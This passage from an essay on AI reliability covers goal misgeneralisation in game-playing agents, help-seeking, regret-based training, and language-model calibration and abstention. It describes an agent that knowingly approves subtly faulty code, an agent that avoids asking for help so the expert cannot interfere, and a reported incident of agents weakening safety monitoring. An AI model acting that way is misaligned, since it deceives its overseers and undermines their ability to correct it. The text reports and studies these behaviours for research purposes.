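A landing network should trace a runway equally well in sunshine and in haze. Engineers encourage this by training on altered copies of images and by using architectures whose answers change little when, for example, an object moves within the picture. Li and colleagues point out that this works against detection, because the more stable a network's answers are under a change, the harder it is to tell from those answers that the change has occurred.

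This doesn't matter for haze that the network handles well, since nobody wants an alarm then. But a single score may fall more for a harmless change than for a harmful one. If haze lowers an image's score by 3 points and a cross lowers it by 1, any threshold that catches the cross in clear weather will also reject open runways in the haze. Making the score less sensitive to both changes would let the network work in haze but would make the cross even harder to detect.

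Outlier exposure improved detection in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but it reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered pictures of the classes it knew, and on pictures of those classes from other collections. Training the network to be unsure about a broad range of images apparently also made it worse at recognising familiar things in unfamiliar forms. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a similar result by Harun and colleagues, who controlled how tightly a network clusters the examples of each class. Tighter clusters made unfamiliar images easier to detect, but the network generalised less well.

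The two aims do not conflict in principle. A representation can discard clouds and keep crosses, and engineers who know which changes are harmful can train for both aims or use a separate network for detection. For changes nobody has thought of, they have to decide how many false alarms to accept. A sensitive detector may be worth having if an alarm only means a radiologist looks at a scan again. It is less suitable for an aircraft, which would eventually run out of fuel if it broke off its approach at every unfamiliar cloud.

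## Goal misgeneralisation and asking for help

An alarm is useful only if it changes what happens next, such as by having an expert take over. Researchers have tried this with agents that play simple video games and show goal misgeneralisation, which means that in new situations they play as skilfully as before but pursue a goal their designers did not intend.

### The coin at the right-hand end

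The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin for a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

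During training, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour, so the reward did not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is simpler or gives more frequent guidance. "Go right" gives guidance at every step, while the coin gives a reward only once. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

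Agents can also fail by losing their ability, or because their designers specified the reward badly:

| Failure | Is the agent still skilful? | Does it earn the specified reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of ability | no | no |
| Badly specified reward | yes | yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | yes | no |

In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was exactly what they wanted, but it learned a different goal. This differs from a loss of ability, which would be the problem if the agent fell into a pit whenever the coin moved. It also differs from a faulty reward. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the wall, it could have run past the coin and still earned the full reward.

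A formal definition has to exclude aimless behaviour, since almost anything an agent does is consistent with some sufficiently odd goal. Let τ be a record of what the agent did in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) P(R)
p_device(τ) = Σ_d P(τ | d) P(d)

R ranges over goals the agent might be pursuing, and d over fixed rules for choosing actions without any goal. P(R) and P(d) are their prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, one agent walked to where the goal had been during training, and the comparison gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. The probability that it was pursuing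 a goal was 7%. In larger games the calculation is impractical, so researchers have to judge from the agent's behaviour.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent behaves optimally under the training reward in every training situation, but in new situations behaves optimally under some other reward and very badly under the original one. They prove that if two such rewards favour the same behaviour throughout training, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one with the wrong goal. The proof does not show how often this will happen.

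Goal misgeneralisation can be hard to detect from scores alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* that got the coin in 59.1% of levels with random coin positions. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent was mostly running into coins by accident.

### An expert on call

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a fixed rule determined whether the agent took its own action or the expert's.

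The rule needed a signal that the agent was unsure. A CoinRun agent computes logits and probabilities for its possible actions, as a classifier does for its labels, and draws an action at random according to the probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tried five signals:

- the highest probability of any action
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action the agent drew
- the logit of that action
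- the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when all actions are equally probable.

They set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of training steps, which made it ask in about 20% of steps. Because an expert's time costs more in some jobs than in others, they did not fix a price for help, and instead compared how often each method got the coin at the same rate of asking.

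The agent did better with any of the five signals than when it played alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and no signal was clearly better than the others. But it mostly asked too late, at the far right wall after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin on the way.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realised at the wall that there was no coin. A simpler explanation is that the level had always ended there during training, so the agent had never learned what to do next. Either way, the agent asks for help after a breakdown in Heidegger's sense. Asking late still helps in CoinRun, because the expert can turn back for the coin, but many mistakes in other settings cannot be undone.

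Trinh and colleagues therefore tried an anomaly detector, which learns to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw image, and the other used the agent's representation, taken from the layer before the output. The agent got the coin more often with either version than with the confidence signals, though only barely with the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. With the representation, the agent asked for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no connection between its requests and the coin.

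An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did significantly better than agents using any of the five confidence signals and about as well as those using the anomaly detectors. To see roughly why, suppose an agent spends 20 steps near the coin and asks for help in 10% of steps. If it asks only at the wall, it never gets help near the coin. If it asks at random, the chance that it asks at least once near the coin is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%, though one step of help may not be enough to get the coin.

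### Was the coin missing from the representation?

To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. This would not be possible in practice, since the new situations would no longer be new. One helper received the raw image and the other received only the agent's representation. Both did far better than the earlier methods, and better than the expert playing alone, but they asked at very different times:

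| Input to the helper | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw image used the coin as its cue for when to ask. The helper with the agent's representation tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could choose the right jump, although it would have had good reason to use the coin too if it could detect it. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation does not capture the coin. The relocation claim would predict this, since the agent could do perfectly well in training by going right.

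Langosco and colleagues found something similar in their own agents. The training method they used also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. But a critic can fail to use information that the network has. When the researchers mapped which pixels influenced the estimate, the map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which suggests that the coin's pixels had some influence.

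Trinh and colleagues' result also has other possible explanations. In many of the helpers' training levels the coin was on a ledge, so asking near ledges was a good strategy even for a helper that could detect coins. The helper may have learned this strategy because it was easier to learn than detecting coins, in which case it had learned a proxy of its own. The helper also had access to only one layer, close to the output, and an earlier layer might still contain information about the coin.

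The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the helper asked near ledges because coins were often there. We would then expect more requests with the coin present, but there were fewer than half as many. So the representation probably contains something that varies with the coin's presence, even if it is only the type of terrain. A more direct test would use labelled examples to train a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer in turn, much as Balachandran did with documents. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that the layer contained little information about the coin that the helper could easily use.

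### Asking in other games

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but each step the expert took reduced the reward. Of the 23 methods compared, none did best in more than 3 environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well.

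Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers on the test conditions. In 15 environments, helpers did better when their input included the raw observation than when they had only the agent's representation or its action probabilities. The problem therefore extends beyond coins on ledges. They suggest that an agent trained only to work alone acquires little easily readable information about when it needs help.

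Danesh and colleagues' most useful idea is a way to choose a threshold for asking for help without access to the new situations. They trained a weakened copy of the agent on only a few levels, then had it play the full range of training levels with the original agent as its expert. The threshold that worked best in this trial usually worked well in the real test. But designing the trial requires some idea of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions, and they left out environments where they could not make the trial realistic enough. In 10 of the 19 environments, a more flexible rule for when to ask could still have improved results a lot.

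### What theory can promise

An agent that can learn from its mistakes needs help less urgently than one whose mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the harder case. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. They assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

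Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe after taking action a in situation x, m(x) is the action the mentor would take there, and L is a constant. If x and x′ are close, following the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x can change the chance of avoiding a catastrophe only slightly.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof adds up a large number of tiny risks. Suppose that situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 times will have no advice for at least 9,000 sections. It guesses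 wrongly in about half of them, and so takes about 450,000 wrong steps. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have caused none.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn. It can then follow its best guess at that policy and ask for help whenever a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor advised the action it is about to take. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. On average, the agent eventually does almost as well as the mentor, without having to try a disastrous action to find out that it is disastrous.

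The catch is how slowly the rate of asking may fall. In the 2025 proof, the number of requests grows at most roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 requests with one dimension but about 530,000 with ten. A game image consists of thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless a few of them can summarise what matters.

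The agent also needs a suitable measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. Normally they would carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. The agent has to be able to tell when it is far from anything familiar, but it does not have to construct the whole measure. If the CoinRun agent measured distance in a representation that left out coins, a level with the coin in the middle could seem familiar, and the agent would then not ask for help. As in detection theory, the guarantee depends on a standard of relevance that the theory does not supply.

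### Three reasons for running past the coin

An agent that runs past the coin could be doing so for any of these reasons:

- Its representation does not contain the change. The coin has moved, but nothing in the layers that choose its actions reflects this.
- Its representation contains the change, but the agent does not treat it as bearing on its goal. The coin affects the network much as a cloud in the background might.
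- It recognises that the coin has moved and that its designers want the coin, but it goes right anyway because that is its goal.

If the network does not represent the coin, an alarm needs another source of information, such as the raw image. If the network represents the coin but does not use it, an alarm based on the representation might be enough. In both cases the agent fails to respond to something relevant, so both belong to the frame problem in its wider sense.

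Another game from Langosco and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell apart the reasons for an agent's behaviour. The agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It must represent keys and chests in some form, since it can collect keys and open chests. Perhaps it did not treat the surplus as a reason to stop collecting, or perhaps collecting keys had become its goal. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory, which fits the second explanation better.

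Friedl and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent could knowingly pursue the wrong goal. Developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The agent therefore earns the same reward whether it learns to judge the code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Later, the agent examines code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. If it learned to predict the engineer, it could detect the fault, work out that the engineer would miss it, and answer that the code is correct.

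This agent takes into account everything relevant to its goal, including the fault and the engineer's blind spot. So its mistake is not a frame-problem failure, and improving its sense of relevance would only make it better at predicting the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce such an agent even if all the feedback during training is correct. The proof assumes that the method does not favour any one of several equally capable agents, and that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situations outside training.

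For the same reason, an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations will not necessarily ask for help in them. Suppose a CoinRun agent's only goal is to reach the right-hand wall, and it can identify every misplaced coin. If it asks for help, the expert will collect the coin, which ends the level before the agent reaches the wall. By the agent's own goal, asking is worth 0 and running on is worth 1, so it will not ask. Being better at spotting misplaced coins would only help it predict when the expert would interfere. This could not happen in Trinh and colleagues' experiment, because a fixed rule, rather than the agent, handed control to the expert whenever the signal crossed the threshold. An agent that decides for itself when to ask must be disposed to defer, as well as able to recognise unfamiliar situations.

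In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, so it would be premature to attribute the incidents to any of these causes.

### Training on situations that separate two goals

If an agent has the wrong goal, changing its training may help more than improving its ability to detect unfamiliar situations. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably when they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In those levels, going right earned the reward only if the agent happened to hit the coin.

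In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated how rare "distinguishing" levels can be. A level is distinguishing if an agent could do as well as possible on a proxy goal and still do badly on the true goal. In one of their games, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to go to that corner, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

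Standard training maximises the average reward, which rare levels hardly affect. Suppose the cheese is not in the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 in the other 99% and, at worst, nothing in that 1%, so it averages at least 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Real training stops short of perfection. If it stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce a mouse that always runs to the corner.

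Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to minimise the worst regret instead of maximising the average reward. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is how much reward it misses there:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected reward and π′ ranges over all possible policies. During training, an adversary looks for levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent practises on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst regret is within ε of the minimum, its expected reward after the shift is within ε of the best possible. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels were at the start.

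The proof assumes a perfect adversary, which nobody has in practice. One program instead stores levels with high estimated regret and returns to them often, and a more advanced one also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the maze with cheese in the corner, standard training failed unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing, but all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. When the more advanced program was given the exact maximum reward for each level, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

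Usually the best possible reward is unknown, so the program uses the best result the agent has achieved on that level so far. In a version of the game with keys and chests, the distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, and the agent rarely achieved a high score on them by chance. The program therefore underestimated how much reward was available, and so how much the agent was missing. The more advanced program then did worse than standard training.

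The method also requires levels in which the two goals require different actions, and a correct reward for those levels. If the cheese is always in the corner, the adversary needs some way to move it. For the landing system, engineers would need a simulator that could put a cross on a runway. A general tool for painting markings might let the adversary produce one even if nobody had thought of it, but the designers would still have to make the reward penalise landing there.

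### Asking about the goal instead of the next move

The expert in Trinh and colleagues' experiment supplied one action at a time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had the agent's designers choose between goals. Their company's proprietary method collected images, without reward information, from 50 levels with randomly placed coins and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. A person could compare a typical image for each and choose the coin. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued both candidates, without the person's answer, got it in 65.4%.

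One answer about the goal can be as useful as many answers about individual moves, but only if the right goal is among the candidates. If the method had not distinguished coins from their surroundings, nobody could have chosen the coin as the goal. The result comes from a single game, and because the method is proprietary, other researchers cannot examine how it finds its candidates.

With a very simple agent, people may be able to read the goal from the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of tests that lead to an action. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve this one layout but had not learned the general goal. A person could discover this fault before the agent met a new layout, without any alarm. A large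 neural network has no such readable list of tests.

### Predictable preferences in unfamiliar mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents with the wrong goal behaved in a fairly orderly way in new situations, so they may not look unsure. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in small mazes that each contained a single object. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on another.

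Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, where it had to choose. There were 276 pairings, including some with a colour and shapes that no agent had trained on, and each agent played 100 games per pairing. To check whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

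If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, this formula implies that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent with erratic or circular preferences would not fit the pattern. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the data, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-back pairs.

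The preferences also depended on an agent's whole training history. Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a value and raising the values of the current goal's features until the goal is attractive enough. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose training stops when an object's colour and shape have a combined value of 4, and increases both equally. An agent that first trains on a red diamond ends up with 2 for red and 2 for diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, it already has 2 for red, so red and cross need to rise by only 1 each:

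| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In a maze with a blue diamond and a black cross, the agent prefers the diamond if blue and black have no value, even though its designers most recently trained it to find a cross. The example shows three effects that Brown and Young observed in real agents: old values persisted, a feature that both goals shared became stronger, and this shared feature left less room for the new feature to gain value. A version of their model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

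So an agent can have a definite preference in a situation unlike any in its training. It may then choose confidently, and a signal based on uncertainty might not trigger. But developers who can predict such preferences from the training history could look for problems before using the agent, without relying on it to notice them.

These predictions come from one type of network, one training method and simple mazes, with a single training run for each agent. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Developers would therefore have to measure which features most influence their own system's choices before they could predict its goals.

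## Whether language-model agents know when a task is beyond them

Users can ask a language-model agent how likely it is to succeed at a task, which they couldn't ask a CoinRun agent. If its estimates were reliable, the agent could hand over tasks it would probably fail instead of attempting them. Researchers have tested such estimates mostly on programming tasks, because they can check them by running the finished code.

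### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it succeeds. If a calibrated agent gives each of 100 tasks a 70% chance of success, it completes about 70 of them. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure is again the AUROC, which here compares the agent's estimates for tasks it completes with its estimates for tasks it fails.

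An agent can have either ability without the other. Suppose that two agents each complete 6 tasks out of 10:

| | Estimate for each task it completes | Estimate for each task it fails | Average estimate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% | 85% | 91% | 1 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks to hand over because they don't distinguish between tasks, and no formula can add that information. Agent B is overconfident by 31 percentage points, but anyone who knows its record can avoid all the failures by taking over every task it rates below 90%. An engineer could also correct B's estimates with a formula fitted to past results, as long as new tasks resemble the old ones.

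Some studies report the Brier score, the average squared difference between an agent's estimated chance of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Agent A scores 0.24 and agent B scores 0.29, so a good Brier score doesn't guarantee that an agent can pick out its failures.

### Estimates before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at predicting their success, except in the Claude family, where stronger models were less overconfident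 and tended to distinguish the two kinds of task better. The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

They then tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure, and could decline any offer. It could solve about half of the tasks. If a model accepts a share a of the tasks it can solve and a share b of those it can't, its expected profit per offer is

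(a − b) / 2 dollars.

Accepting everything therefore earns nothing on average, while accepting 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others would earn 20 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so the main problem was those estimates rather than a willingness to take risks.

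In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success again after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their estimates at first, but their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

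### Judging finished work

An agent's assessment might be more reliable once it has a finished solution to examine. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance of success. The second copy made its estimate either before the work, when it saw only the task and the existing code, or afterwards, when it also saw the proposed change.

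| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution did not help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the judge from what makes the task hard. In one case, the judge gave a 45% chance of success before seeing the solution, because it was unclear what the browser called a certain setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy-looking change that turned out to fail.

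An AUROC of 0.62 is not much use for deciding which tasks to hand to a person. Suppose an agent fails 65 tasks out of 100, and its estimates of its chance of success follow normal distributions with the same spread for successes and failures. If a person takes over the 20 tasks with the lowest estimates, about 16 of them will be failures, compared with about 13 if the 20 were chosen at random.

The judges also gave estimates partway through the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, whereas Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend for Sonnet models. One difference is that the agents in their study assessed their own work as they continued it, while here another copy of the model reviewed the record. But the estimates were almost as low for successes as for failures, so they were little help in deciding when to stop.

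Asking the judge to look for bugs produced more accurate estimates than asking whether the code change was correct. For one change that failed, a standard judge estimated an 85% chance of success. A judge looking for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%. On average, looking for bugs reduced the calibration error (the typical gap between estimates and actual success rates) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

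For the GPT model, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for successes and failures. Applying a simple formula fitted to the model's ordinary estimates gave far better calibration, with an error of 0.01, but it left the ranking of the tasks unchanged, so the corrected model was much like agent A. For the other two models, confidence fell more for failures than for successes. This suggests that they were finding real faults, although the differences were not statistically significant.

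A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much either, because the models evidently misjudged many of the same tasks. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Smaller, larger and newer models

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared three models on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest open models, while the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The table gives the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

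| Model | TBLite (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

The largest model was the least overconfident, but size can't be the whole explanation. Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, is much less overconfident than the original at the same size. Some of the difference also arises because no estimate can exceed 100%, which leaves more successful models less room for overconfidence. The best systems on Terminal-Bench 2.1 succeed 87.4% of the time, so they could overestimate their success rate by at most 12.6 percentage points.

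On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its estimate, but Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. Perhaps Qwen3.5-9B was judging how hard the task looked without considering its own abilities. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its forecast was reasonable. But when it reviewed the attempts afterwards, it rated 31 of them as successes.

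None of these three studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those that Kaddour and colleagues tested are also well behind today's best. Current models succeed far more often, so Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point gap can't be used to estimate their overconfidence. Their higher success rates don't show that they are better at identifying the tasks they will fail, and among the older models, the more capable ones were not reliably better at this.

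### Known and unknown names

An agent's stated estimate might be poor even if the network contains a better signal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models for questions about people and things. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's representation down into a few active features from a very large set. The questions covered basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

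Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One of the "unknown" features responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called *20 Angry Men*. To find out whether these features affect what the model does, Ferrando and colleagues changed its representation x directly:

x_new = x + αd,

where d is the direction that corresponds to the feature and α sets the strength of the change. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question in a test on unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. When the researchers removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often.

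The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by reducing the weight that later attention heads, some of which normally retrieve facts about the name, give to it. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in a version of the model trained only to predict text, so prediction alone had led the network to distinguish known names from unknown ones. Later training for conversation apparently connected this existing signal to declining to answer.

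Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude, which declines to speculate by default and answers only when something, such as recognising a name, inhibits this reluctance. The mechanism has the same weakness as the robot cricket's, because the cue may be present without what it usually indicates. A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to stop the model from declining even when it lacks the requested fact.

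A model can also recognise a name and still recall a false fact about it. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic, and changing the recognition features still affected its output as usual.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that could predict errors among the questions the model answered. In a small Gemma model, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The network thus contained information about its ignorance that its direct answers did not reflect.

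### A push to answer and a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why a model may answer despite such signals. They gave ten models questions with and without enough information to answer them, and measured each model's preference just before its first word:

Δ = z_answer − z_abstain.

Here z_answer is the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer, and z_abstain is the highest logit of any token that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The model tends to answer when Δ is positive, and the sign of Δ matched whether it answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

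Unanswerable questions usually had a lower Δ, which separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the model's preference had shifted towards abstaining, but not far enough.

Because a transformer adds up the outputs of its parts, Nguyen and colleagues could split Δ into contributions from each attention head and each of the other processing blocks. Parts in earlier layers tended to raise Δ, which favours answering, and parts in later layers tended to lower it. With invented numbers, if the early parts contribute +5 and the later ones −2, then Δ is 3 and the model answers, even though some of its parts have responded to the missing information.

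The parts that mattered most made up about 5% of a typical model. A small classifier that read their activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did, with fewer than half as many unnecessary refusals. It also worked on question sets it had not been trained on. However, amplifying the parts that favour abstaining, even by a factor of 1,000, hardly reduced unsupported answers, so the problem is not just that the signal for abstaining is too weak. The useful information seems to lie in the pattern of activity across many parts, and some of it is lost when the model adds them up.

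The main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and a follow-up tested models with up to 35 billion. The strongest current models may combine these signals better. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain.

### Exams that reward guessing

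Training may explain why models answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from a blank, and guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers who select models for high scores therefore favour models that guess.

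Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain.

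A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how ordinary scoring by accuracy can discourage an improvement. Gemini 3 Pro answered 4,326 factual questions, getting 71% right and 28% wrong. When it instead answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, it got 9% wrong but only 61% right, so a ranking by accuracy would favour the original method.

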